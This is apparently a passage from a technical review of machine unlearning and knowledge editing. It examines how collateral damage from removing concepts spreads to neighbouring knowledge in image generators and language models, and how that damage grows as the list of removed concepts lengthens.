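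Variants can survive erasure even when they are targeted. When Saha and colleagues tried to erase all 63 variants of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. Targeting synonyms may also reduce damage to related concepts. Amara and colleagues found fewer visible distortions in images of related concepts when they erased a concept together with its synonyms (quality score 78.3) than when they erased it alone (71.9).

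As the list of prohibited concepts grows, the same concept may be labelled both "keep" and "erase". A panda, for example, might be a concept to keep for one request and to erase for another, in which case it has to be erased. The status of a supertype can change too. With nine of 19 birds erased, a prompt for "bird" should still produce one of the other ten. If the list grew to include all 19, and the model had learned no others, any recognisable bird would be a sign of incomplete erasure. "Bird" would then be a target, and the test plan should list it as one in advance.

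## How far damage spreads from a single removal

Suppose that removing one concept lowers the scores of its 20 nearest neighbours by 5 points each and affects nothing else. A hundred removals scattered across the model would then lower the scores of 2,000 concepts by 5 points each, and most of those concepts would stay usable. A hundred removals clustered around the same 20 neighbours would probably ruin all 20. But if each removal also lowered the score of every other concept by a tenth of a point, a hundred removals could lower scores by 10 points across everything the model can do, wherever the targets were.

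Removing scattered concepts is less damaging here only in that it wipes out no single ability. Removing clustered concepts could do less total harm across all concepts, because a model can lose an ability only once. In either case, a developer with a long list needs to know how quickly damage falls off with distance from a removed concept, and whether it ever reaches zero.

### A damage curve for hazardous biology

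The ripple effect, as Rinberg and colleagues define it, is the loss curve L(d, N) for a single removal. If U(θ, c′) is the original model's accuracy on questions about concept c′, and U(θ′, c′) is the edited model's, the ripple effect at distance x from the target c is

R(x) = average, over concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x, of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)]

If damage is local, R falls to zero as x grows. If the curve levels off above zero, even unrelated concepts lose something.

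Their software builds the test in four stages:

1. A language model names the topic of each question about the material to be removed. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin becomes *Bacillus anthracis*.
2. A search engine ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic.
3. The language model extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The original and edited models answer the questions, and the software averages the losses by distance.

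This process started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions on hazardous biology, and produced 584 seed topics and 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the ten closest articles include influenza A, "herd immunity" falls between ranks 250 and 500, and articles beyond rank 500 include lists of films. The ranking has odd failures, such as placing an album called Agent Orange closest to the herbicide of the same name. People who compared pairs of topics agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The curve is therefore informative about broad bands of distance rather than individual ranks.

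Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight did the most damage near the targets, but they differed further out. With ELM, which trains the model to respond as if it had never learned the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and TAR is designed to stop later fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge. RR and PB&J, which redirect or project away internal activations, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original, so the paper's conclusion that all eight methods do real damage far from the target is too strong. Methods that suppressed the target most also tended to do the most distant damage, so the differences between methods may partly come from how strongly each one erased the target.

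The curves depended much less on the model than on the method. ELM produced almost the same curve on four model families. RMU pushes activations for hazardous text in a random direction, and its curves were also almost the same on the two families where the researchers tested it. This suggests that the methods cause the damage, but the evidence isn't decisive because models trained on similar text may share representations between concepts in similar ways. A given method would then do similar damage to all of them.

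The benchmark probably makes the damage look less local than it is. Each edit removed hazardous biology as a whole, but Rinberg and colleagues measure distance from one seed topic at a time. An article far from anthrax may be next to ricin, and they count it at both distances. On average, each question is counted at nearly eight distances. Measuring the distance to the nearest target instead would probably give a steeper curve.

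The answer key is also unbalanced, with B or C correct for 82% of the questions. A broken model that always answered C would score 44%, while one that always answered A would score 10%. Some differences between methods could therefore come from which letter a damaged model defaults to.

Damage drops most sharply just outside the target. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics, or even on differently worded questions about the same topic. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. Part of the gap comes from how they measure distance, since it shrinks substantially when they use embedding similarity instead of rank. The rest suggests that these methods suppress answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. If so, neighbouring topics may show less damage partly because the removal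 was shallow.

### Fifty passages at a time

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used much smaller targets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets from a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity on the target passages, on other passages from the same domain and on passages from the other nine domains. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, and for a separate check using multiple-choice questions about the passages. The third and fifth columns give each loss as a share of the loss on the target.

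| Text tested | Perplexity ratio | Share of target's loss (logarithms) | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5.20 | 1.00 | 9.3 | 1.00 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 0.81 | 3.6 | 0.39 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 0.54 | 2.9 | 0.31 |

The damage declines with distance from the removed subject, but it reaches unrelated subjects too. Removing fifty passages on one subject more than doubled the perplexity of text on unrelated subjects. Perplexity rose almost as much on text from the same domain as on the target. For accuracy, most of the decline in damage is between the target and the rest of its domain, which lost only 0.7 points more than other domains. Perplexity also reflects a general loss of fluency, and a model can become less fluent and still pick the right answer.

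Gradient ascent is close to a worst case because it includes nothing to protect other text. Su and colleagues also tried NPO, a more restrained form of gradient ascent, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own outputs after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten. The damage still declined with distance. These methods did less harm elsewhere, partly because they removed less, raising perplexity on the target by only 5 to 65%.

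To allow for this, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) ÷ log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means perfectly selective forgetting, and a ρ of 1 means that performance fell as much on the evaluation set as on the target. The third column of the table applies this formula to the averages. Although ρ is useful for comparing removals of different strength, it becomes unstable when the model has barely forgotten anything. If perplexity rises by 5% on the target and 3% elsewhere, ρ is 0.61, which is worse than the distant value for gradient ascent, even though the model has hardly changed.

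### Predicting the damage in advance

Su and colleagues then tried to predict ρ before any unlearning, using 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings. They trained three kinds of regression model on all but one domain and predicted the damage for the left-out domain. The best model for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ. The distance between the average embeddings was the strongest single predictor, and damage tended to be lower when the distance was greater.

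The predictions are less reliable than these figures suggest. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of variation that one predictive model explained fell from 87% to 26% on a tenth domain held out of the whole procedure, while a simpler model still explained 75%. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the predictor ranks pairs of sets by damage. For UNDIAL, it reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 on both language models in one place and 0.59 on Llama in another, apparently for the same test.

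Even a correlation of 0.59 could help a developer decide which neighbours to test first. But the predictor was trained on single removals from an otherwise untouched model. A developer could add up its predictions to estimate an additive baseline for a long list, but that baseline would not account for interactions between removals.

### One concept at a time in an image generator

Removing a single concept seems to cause more localized damage in image generators. When Bui and colleagues erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the damage, measured by a classifier's top five guesses, stayed mostly within the target's group. Only two concepts, bell cote and oboe, were damaged regardless of which concept was erased. The pattern held whether they mapped the target to an empty prompt, a related concept or an unrelated one, although mapping it to a closely related concept that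 was not a synonym preserved the other concepts best.

When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion v2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector. The oboe's fragility therefore seems to depend on how well a particular model has learned it.

Damage may be easier to detect in these fragile concepts than in others. If the original model draws a school bus correctly almost every time, its pictures can get somewhat worse before "school bus" drops out of the classifier's top five guesses. If the classifier recognises the model's oboes only 60% of the time, even a small decline in quality can lower that rate. A slight loss across all concepts would then show up only in the weakest ones, which is what Bui and colleagues found. Another possible explanation is that weak concepts vary more after any change to the weights.

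Another of their experiments lends some support to the first explanation. They erased five of ten easily recognised objects together and measured the other five, repeating this for four splits. The ten objects come from ImageNet and have little in common, including a church, a golf ball and a parachute. The classifier's top five guesses included the kept objects in 97.6% of the original model's pictures, but in only 56.1% after erasure with ESD and 72.8% after MACE. The figure was 95.6% after AGE, the method Bui and colleagues propose, which chooses a closely related anchor for each target. AGE also erased the targets more thoroughly than ESD did, so weaker erasure does not explain its advantage over ESD.

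Five scattered removals can severely damage unrelated objects, even though single removals seemed to leave such objects intact. A clean result for one target therefore does not guarantee a clean result for a short list. The two experiments used different sets of objects, so they do not show how the loss grew between one removal and five.

### Losses that standard tests miss

A fixed test can detect damage only in the areas its designers chose to cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., 2025) searches for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions that the original model answers well but the edited model answers badly. The answers to these questions do not appear in the forget set.

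They search in two ways. The first looks at adjacent questions. A language model takes keywords from the forget set and writes harmless questions about them. If a harmful passage describes mixing chemicals, the question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. The second adapts to the edited model. Another language model writes questions, the edited model answers them, and a judge model grades the answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the question writer for valid, varied questions that get bad answers.

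The table gives results for four unlearning methods. Ko and colleagues used three of them, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, to remove 50 harmful question-and-answer samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. They used the fourth, RMU, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. LLMU and GAKL are based on gradient ascent, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. MT-Bench is a standard test of open-ended answers. A judge model grades these answers, and the answers to the adjacent questions, from 1 to 10.

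| Method | MMLU accuracy, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Adjacent questions, before and after | Adjacent answers with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.7, 5.1 | 7.3, 3.5 | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.7, 5.5 | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.7, 6.0 | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.3, 7.0 | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% |

MMLU missed nearly all of this damage. MT-Bench detected some of it, especially for LLMU, so open-ended questions are a better check than multiple choice, even when they are unrelated to the target.

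After RMU, 98.7% of the answers to the adaptive search's questions (74 of 75) received the lowest grade, although the original model had averaged 7.7 on the same questions. The search kept only questions that the edited model had answered as badly as possible, so this result shows that the edit damaged some of the model's knowledge, but not how much.

The locations of the holes are more informative. RMU's holes stayed within biomedicine, on subjects such as vaccines and virus detection, even though the search had also started from general questions based on Wikipedia. The holes left by the other three methods reached cooking, entertainment and folklore. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". The search for these three had started partly from questions about common misconceptions, which may explain why it found holes in folklore, but not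 why the models had lost the answers.

Most of the adjacent damage came as the last harmful answers were removed. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4% of the model's answers on the forget set were still harmful, and its adjacent score had fallen only from 7.3 to 7.0. By step 740, none of the answers were harmful, but the adjacent score had dropped to 3.4. The loss also varies a lot between runs. When Ko and colleagues ran LLMU three times with all the weights trainable, the adjacent score averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.

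Ko and colleagues added the questions the model had failed to the retain set, ran unlearning again and repeated the search, for three rounds. The adjacent score rose to 6.1, fell to 2.4 and rose again to 4.7. Every search still found new questions that the model failed, with 87 to 95% of answers receiving the lowest grade. A retain set protects the questions it contains better than the ones it leaves out, much as listed celebrities fared better than unlisted material in image generators.

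### When the neighbour shares only a format

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that take both images and text. Its 800 fixed prompts borrow the structure of harmful answers, such as numbered steps or phrases like "pack tightly into", and apply it to harmless tasks such as baking a cake. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, average answer quality fell from 7.17 out of 10 to 1.47 after RMU, and to 3.96 after preference optimisation, which trains the model to decline harmful requests. After preference optimisation, the model also refused a third of the harmless prompts. Scores on MMVet, a general test of such models, hardly changed.

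Scores did fall on other standard tests. On VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, they fell from 39.6 to 31.7 after RMU and to 29.1 after preference optimisation. You and colleagues also propose a remedy that shields general language patterns from the forgetting step. On LLaVA, it restored answer quality to 7.07 while eliminating harmful answers, which suggests that this damage was avoidable. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B, however, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 80%.

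Whether such damage counts as local depends on how distance is measured. Baking is far from weapons in a tree of categories or a ranking of Wikipedia articles, but a model may use much the same internal features for step-by-step instructions on either. Some damage may therefore be far from the removed concept in subject but close to it in format.

### A small distant loss, repeated

Damage usually declines with distance from the removed concept, but how far it reaches depends heavily on the method. RMU on biology, the two activation-based methods in RippleBench and most single removals in image generators did little visible harm to distant concepts. Gradient ascent with nothing to protect other text did harm everywhere. The tree-based tests of image generators found average losses of 25 points or more on mostly distant concepts, which is further evidence against a general rule that damage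 stays local.

In a typical case, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026, *What Should LLMs Forget*) used NPO to make Llama 3 8B forget facts about well-known people. The model's score on the facts to be forgotten fell from 76.9 to 31.5, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 72.1. Scores fell more on retained facts closer to the forget set, as the theory of local forgetting predicts. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

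That half-point could be noise, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a sampling error of about 0.4 points at this level of accuracy. If it is real and each further removal lowers the score by the same amount, the model would be guessing after 77 removals. A loss of a tenth of a point would be even harder to detect after one removal, but a hundred such losses would add up to 10 points. A 1% rise in perplexity per removal is also easy to overlook, but a hundred such rises would multiply perplexity by 2.7, a larger increase than gradient ascent caused on distant text in the experiments of Su and colleagues.

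The losses may not add up this way. If the disturbances partly cancel, as unrelated removals do in the linear memory, a loss of 0.1 points after one removal could grow to 1 point after 100 removals, rather than 10 points. The loss could also level off early, or stay undetectable for dozens of removals and then grow quickly. A test after one removal cannot distinguish these cases, because the first loss can be equally small in all of them.

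## How damage grows with the count in image generators

Since 2024, researchers have measured how damage changes with the length of the list of prohibited concepts, but mostly on one image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, and at only two to four lengths per study. The results depend heavily on which concepts the method protected and how thoroughly it erased the targets.

### From one celebrity to a hundred

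Lu and colleagues introduced the test design that later studies followed, at a time when most methods handled fewer than five concepts. They erased 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities from separate copies of the model. After each edit, they generated 2,500 pictures of the same 100 people the model was meant to retain. They plotted most of the results without giving the values. With MACE, a combined score for erasure and preservation fell noticeably between 10 and 100 targets, and they warn that this trend could prevent the method from erasing thousands of concepts.

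UCE, the closed-form edit, did worse. Its recognition of kept celebrities fell quickly beyond ten targets, and its pictures for ordinary captions deteriorated badly. In a similar test with 100 artists, UCE lowered the CLIP score for 100 kept artists from 28.90 to 25.70, and the score for ordinary captions much further, from 31.34 to 19.17. In the celebrity test, UCE protected only the 100 kept people. If it likewise protected only the kept artists here, most of the damage fell on material outside the protected list. MACE, which also protects general captions, scored 28.58 on the kept artists and 29.51 on the ordinary captions.

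Some older methods seem to do no damage however many concepts they target, because they hardly erase anything. When Forget-Me-Not, an early fine-tuning method, was used to erase 100 artists, the scores for both the targeted and the kept artists were the same as in the original model.

*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the celebrity test with MACE and with its own method, which trains the model to follow the denoising path of a harmless prompt when given the target's name. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a face-recognition program identified the right person.

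| Celebrities erased | MACE: targets | MACE: kept | EraseFlow: targets | EraseFlow: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 81.88 | 1.40 | 84.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 82.56 | 28.00 | 71.80 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 74.32 | 65.60 | 65.65 |

MACE did no measurable extra harm as the number of targets rose from 1 to 5. It then lost 8 points between 5 and 100 targets, an average of less than a tenth of a point per added target. There were no tests between 5 and 100, so the loss could have built up evenly or come mostly near the end of that range.

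EraseFlow lost 13 points by the fifth target and only 6 more by the hundredth. By then the method had stopped erasing selectively, so the slower loss is not evidence of saturation. The edited model drew erased and kept celebrities equally recognisably, but both less recognisably than it had drawn the kept ones after a single removal. The same happened with 100 artistic styles, where the erased styles scored 22.90 and the kept ones 22.50. Kusumba and colleagues suggest that edits for visually similar concepts, such as faces, interfere with one another.

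The two tests of MACE also disagree. After 100 removals, Lu and colleagues' score for kept celebrities was 84.56%, 10 points higher than Kusumba and colleagues' score. This gap is larger than the drop Kusumba and colleagues measured between 5 and 100 targets. Stronger erasure in Kusumba and colleagues' test may explain part of the gap, since none of their targets were still recognisable, while a few of Lu and colleagues' were. The shape of a growth curve that combines results from different papers could therefore be due to differences in set-up.

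Tests on longer lists are rare. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods lose image quality beyond about 100 edits, and tests its own method with around 1,000.

### Ten objects, then twenty

Tu and colleagues give the most useful figures on objects. They compared MACE, which trains one adapter per target, with SuPLoRA, which trains one per supertype. After each edit, they generated eight pictures of each of 100 kept objects and 100 kept celebrities. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that classifiers recognised.

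| Objects erased | Celebrities erased | Kept objects: MACE | Kept objects: SuPLoRA | Kept celebrities: MACE | Kept celebrities: SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 92.87 | 93.38 | 83.87 | 84.63 |
| 20 | 0 | 79.87 | 82.50 | 81.00 | 83.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 81.25 | 87.00 | 81.62 | 81.63 |
| 20 | 20 | 59.12 | 73.88 | 76.62 | 82.00 |
| 30 | 30 | 50.63 | 65.00 | 78.50 | 83.38 |

The last row also includes four terms for nudity and sexual content, which makes 64 targets in all.

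Erasing the second ten objects with MACE lowered accuracy on kept objects by 13.0 points. The drop from the first ten can only be given as a range, because the table lacks the original model's score on the same kept objects. Tu and colleagues report that the original model averaged 97.37% on all 130 objects they selected, 30 to be erased and 100 to be kept. Its average on the kept objects was therefore between 96.6%, if it drew all 30 targets perfectly, and 100%. This means that erasing the first ten lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 7.1 points, much less than erasing the second ten did.

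These limits assume that the original model would score equally well on a fresh batch of pictures. It would probably do slightly worse, because Tu and colleagues chose the 130 objects for their high scores, and some of those scores will have been high by chance. That would make the first loss even smaller. Sampling error is about 1.4 points for a score near 80%, too little to explain the difference.

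The steeper loss does not show that the removals made one another worse. Tu and colleagues did not remove each object alone, so the combined loss cannot be compared with the sum of the individual losses. The loss may have steepened because the second ten objects were closer to the kept ones.

Whether the damage steepens also depends on the scale. With 97.37% as the starting point, the original model produced about 37 recognisable pictures for every unrecognisable one. The ratio fell to 13 to 1 after ten removals and 4 to 1 after twenty. Each batch of ten cut the odds of a recognisable picture to about a third, so on this scale the damage appears to grow steadily. The first few removals may do more harm than the percentages suggest, because a classifier overlooks small flaws.

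SuPLoRA followed a similar pattern, losing between 3.2 and 6.6 points with the first ten objects and 10.9 with the second ten. Its advantage over MACE on kept objects was half a point after ten removals, 2.6 points after twenty, and 14.8 points after twenty objects and twenty celebrities. In that last test, it also erased the target objects more thoroughly, leaving 1.9% recognisable compared with 5.3% for MACE. A developer who compared the two methods on ten targets would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

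For MACE, damage grows more slowly at the end of the table. The last 24 targets added 8.5 points of damage, compared with about 21 for the twenty before them. Weaker erasure probably explains some of this, since the share of target objects still recognisable rose from 5.3% to 9.2%. The results also vary by a few points between experiments. In Tu and colleagues' ablation, where SuPLoRA erased its targets more thoroughly, it kept 61.5% of objects recognisable rather than 65.0%.

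### Damage from faces to objects

With MACE, erasing celebrities harmed a model's pictures of objects such as pineapples and speedboats nearly as much as erasing other objects did, although it should do little harm if damage falls with distance. After ten objects had been erased, erasing ten more lowered the score on kept objects by 13.0 points, and erasing ten celebrities instead lowered it by 11.6. Sampling error alone could account for the difference. With SuPLoRA, the drops were 10.9 and 6.4 points, so the type of target mattered more.

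The damage was much smaller in the other direction. Under MACE, erasing ten more objects lowered accuracy on kept celebrities by 2.9 points, and erasing ten celebrities lowered it by 2.3.

MACE's protection of certain celebrities may explain the asymmetry better than distance does. Almost all the people in Tu and colleagues' kept group are on the list of celebrities that MACE protects when it erases others. When MACE erases objects, it protects no list of other objects and only limits the overall change to the weights. Tu and colleagues ran the older methods with their original settings. If those settings included the celebrity list, the edit could disturb objects more freely than faces.

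The mixed lists also come closest to showing additive growth. Under MACE, adding ten celebrities to a list of ten erased objects lowered the score on the kept objects by 1.16 points per celebrity, and adding twenty celebrities to twenty objects lowered it by 1.04 points per celebrity. The loss per celebrity was therefore about the same when both parts of the list doubled. But this is only one comparison, and no test measured the damage from erasing celebrities alone.

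Other methods gave very different results on the full list of 64 targets:

| Method | Target objects still recognisable | Kept objects | Kept celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ESD, all layers except cross-attention | 1.3% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 15.4% | 52.5% | 3.4% |
| UCE | 7.8% | 47.9% | 73.6% |
| SPM | 65.0% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| SuPLoRA | 4.2% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

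Forget-Me-Not and both versions of ESD were built for single targets, so Tu and colleagues applied them to the list by training on one randomly chosen target at each step. Changing only the cross-attention layers left about half the objects recognisable but almost no celebrities, so the same edit can damage two domains to very different degrees. SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, preserved nearly as many non-target objects as SuPLoRA but failed to remove most of the target objects.

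With 64 targets, accuracy on kept objects ranged from 0 to 65% across methods. The choice of method can therefore matter more than adding dozens of targets.

### What general quality scores miss

FID on unrelated captions hardly reflected this damage. For MACE, it was 18.37 after erasing ten objects, 18.75 after twenty, and 18.05 after twenty objects and twenty celebrities. The last score is the best of the three, although by then the model had lost more than a third of its accuracy on kept objects.

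The CLIP score on the same captions did fall as the count grew, from 31.81 after ten objects to 30.54 after the twenty objects and twenty celebrities, and to 30.04 after the full list. Kusumba and colleagues saw the same pattern in MACE, whose FID stayed near 17.7 between 1 and 100 erased celebrities while its caption CLIP score fell from 26.19 to 23.77. A developer who can run only one general test should probably choose the CLIP score, though it falls by only a point or two even when the loss on kept objects is large.

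Erasing celebrities can also damage the supertype "person". Celebrities look different from one another, but a model draws all of them with features it also needs for an anonymous person. Tu and colleagues show pictures in which "person" deteriorates as the list of erased celebrities grows. After erasing the full list, which includes 30 celebrities and nine birds, they found that models edited with MACE, SPM and a third method could no longer draw coherent images of some supertypes. In a related result, Lu and colleagues had found that after ESD erased 100 celebrities, prompts for those celebrities often produced no face at all.

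No published score measures the loss of "person" separately. Tu and colleagues report a CLIP score averaged over all the supertypes. Between the shortest and longest lists, it fell from 26.58 to 25.51 with MACE and from 26.97 to 26.09 with SuPLoRA. If the roughly 15 supertypes on the longest list count equally, a drop of 9 points on "person" alone would lower the average by 0.6, about the gap between the two methods on that list. A longer list of objects also brings in new supertypes, so the average covers a different set each time. This may be why SuPLoRA's score rose to 27.35 after twenty objects.

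Scoring "person" separately after 5, 10, 20 and 30 celebrity removals would take little work and would show whether the supertype degrades gradually or suddenly.

### Suppression that holds from two concepts to seven

The main contrary evidence comes from a run-time method called EBSG. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses it to suppress up to seven broad kinds of harmful content at once. At each denoising step, EBSG checks whether the picture is heading toward a prohibited concept. If so, it finds the affected region and steers it toward a safe alternative, such as a clothed person in place of a naked one.

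The researchers used 60 prompts for each concept and had a vision-language model grade the pictures. The safety rate is the share of pictures graded safe or only partly harmful. EBSG's average safety rate was 76.7% with two concepts suppressed, 81.7% with three and 73.1% with seven. SAFREE, an earlier run-time method that removes the harmful part of a prompt's embeddings, had lower averages of 65.0%, 52.8% and 41.9% at the same counts.

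These averages cover different concepts at each length, as Kil and colleagues acknowledge. Their results for individual concepts allow a fairer comparison. Each row below follows the same concepts across the table.

| Concepts scored | Method | Each suppressed alone | Only these suppressed | All seven suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, violent | EBSG | 93.3 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| Sexual, violent | SAFREE | 78.3 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
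| Sexual, violent, shocking | EBSG | 93.3 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Sexual, violent, shocking | SAFREE | 79.4 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| All seven | EBSG | 73.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| All seven | SAFREE | 54.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |

SAFREE's average fell between two concepts and seven because the added concepts were harder. It still suppressed the first two or three about as well when the list grew to seven. It did lose effectiveness when the list grew from one concept to two or three. EBSG's results varied more than its averages suggest. Suppressing all seven concepts together weakened its results on five, including a 10-point drop for sexual content, but improved them by 8 points for self-harm and 18 points for illegal activity.

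These results measure erasure strength rather than collateral damage. The closest evidence on damage is the share of pictures that no longer contained anything relevant to the prompt, such as a nudity prompt that produced no person. Averaged over the seven concepts, this share rose from 14.3% to 19.1% with EBSG when all seven were suppressed together, and from 3.6% to 30.0% with SAFREE. Some side effects therefore grew with the number of suppressed concepts, but these prompts were meant to produce harmful pictures, so they cannot show the effect on harmless subjects such as toucans.

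A longer list should also harm a run-time method, but in a different way from an edit to the weights. EBSG changes a picture only when its check detects a prohibited concept, so only false alarms can damage the pictures from harmless prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that each concept on the list sets off a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others. With seven concepts, about 7% of harmless prompts would trigger the method, and with a hundred, 63% would. The distinction that *DyME* draws is useful here because a long list can still damage the picture from a prompt that names one target, if the other entries trigger by mistake. With a perfect detector, the length of the list would not matter.

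### Fitting a curve to so few points

The object results for MACE cover two list lengths, and the starting score is estimated. Measured from the 97.37% average, the loss is 4.5 points after ten objects and 17.5 after twenty, which is close to growth with the square of the count. Given the limits on the starting score, the exponent could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2. Squared growth would predict a loss of 70 points after forty targets. The measured loss after twenty objects and twenty celebrities was 38 points, so squared growth does not continue to forty targets, at least for a mixed list.

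In the MACE results up to 64 targets, damage fits an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. But a classifier whose score is barely affected by small flaws and cannot fall below zero would tend to produce this shape on its own. Damage to kept objects did not level off early, since the second ten removals clearly did more visible harm than the first ten.

In Lu and colleagues' test, removing 100 celebrities with MACE lowered recognition of the kept celebrities by 9 points, a smaller loss than kept objects showed after 20 object removals in Tu and colleagues' test. Protection is again a likely reason, because MACE protected the kept celebrities by name and Lu and colleagues raised the weight on them as the list grew. A single figure for the loss per removed concept would therefore be misleading for image generators, even for one method on one model.

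Extending these numbers to newer generators is riskier still, because every series above comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model. Kusumba and colleagues also tested their method on FLUX, but only for nudity, and found smaller gains than on v1.4. Kil and colleagues tried EBSG on Stable Diffusion 3, suppressing one concept at a time, and its average safety rate was 65.0%, compared with 73.6% on v1.4. On FLUX, they set the steering strength between 0.75 and 2 for the seven concepts, compared with 7.5 to 30 on v1.4. A setting safe for a hundred removals on the old model may be far too strong or too weak on a new one.

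Edits may also damage more concepts in newer models. Tu and colleagues left artistic styles out of their study because v1.4 draws few of them reliably, apart from famous ones such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. A generator that can draw hundreds of styles well has many more neighbouring concepts that an edit could damage. To measure how damage grows in that model, a developer would have to repeat the whole series on it, using several list lengths between 10 and 100 and scoring the unedited model on the same kept concepts.

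## What happens to a language model after many knowledge edits

Studies of image generators rarely remove more than a hundred concepts, but researchers have made thousands of knowledge edits to a single language model, and recently hundreds of thousands. These experiments are the longest record of what happens to a model as changes accumulate. In knowledge editing, a fact is represented as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami), and an edit replaces the object.

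### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME, from 2022, and MEMIT, from 2023, are the methods that most later work builds on. Both treat the weight matrix W in certain middle layers of a language model as a linear memory. The key stands for a subject, and the output, called the value, carries facts about it. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe how ROME works:

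1. Place the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text, record the key at the last piece of the name each time, and average the results to get k*.
2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model produce the new object without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, while disturbing the outputs for other stored keys as little as possible.

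For any other key k, this change shifts the output by

(v* − Wk*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k*) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C records how the model's stored keys vary. The ratio is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for a subject whose key has little in common with it. MEMIT can fit thousands of facts in one calculation, and it spreads the change over several layers.

### Six tests of a single edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks what else changes after an edit. In this paper, "ripple effect" means the further changes that an edit logically requires, which is narrower than its meaning in RippleBench. One example edit falsely adds Nicholas Carminowe to the musician Prince's siblings.

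| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
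| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

If a model fails any of the first four tests, the edit has not fully taken effect. For a removal, this would mean the erasure was too weak. Only failures on the last two tests are collateral damage.

The benchmark has 5,000 edits according to the abstract, but the detailed count is 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions. Across the models tested, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38% and 66% over the six criteria. They got at least 87% correct on aliases but did much worse on most other criteria.

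The damage from a single edit is hard to see in an average of all six scores. Cohen and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the starting score on relation specificity is 100%. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly. LLaMA 7B answered 38.9% correctly for random subjects and 20.6% for popular ones.

The weight changes may not have caused all of this loss. When the researchers left LLaMA's weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", it scored 69.6% and 78.0% on the same criterion. Mentioning a new fact about someone can disrupt a model's answers to other questions about them. The benchmark leaves out distant facts, so it does not measure whether changing the capital of France affects what the model says about the population of Poland.

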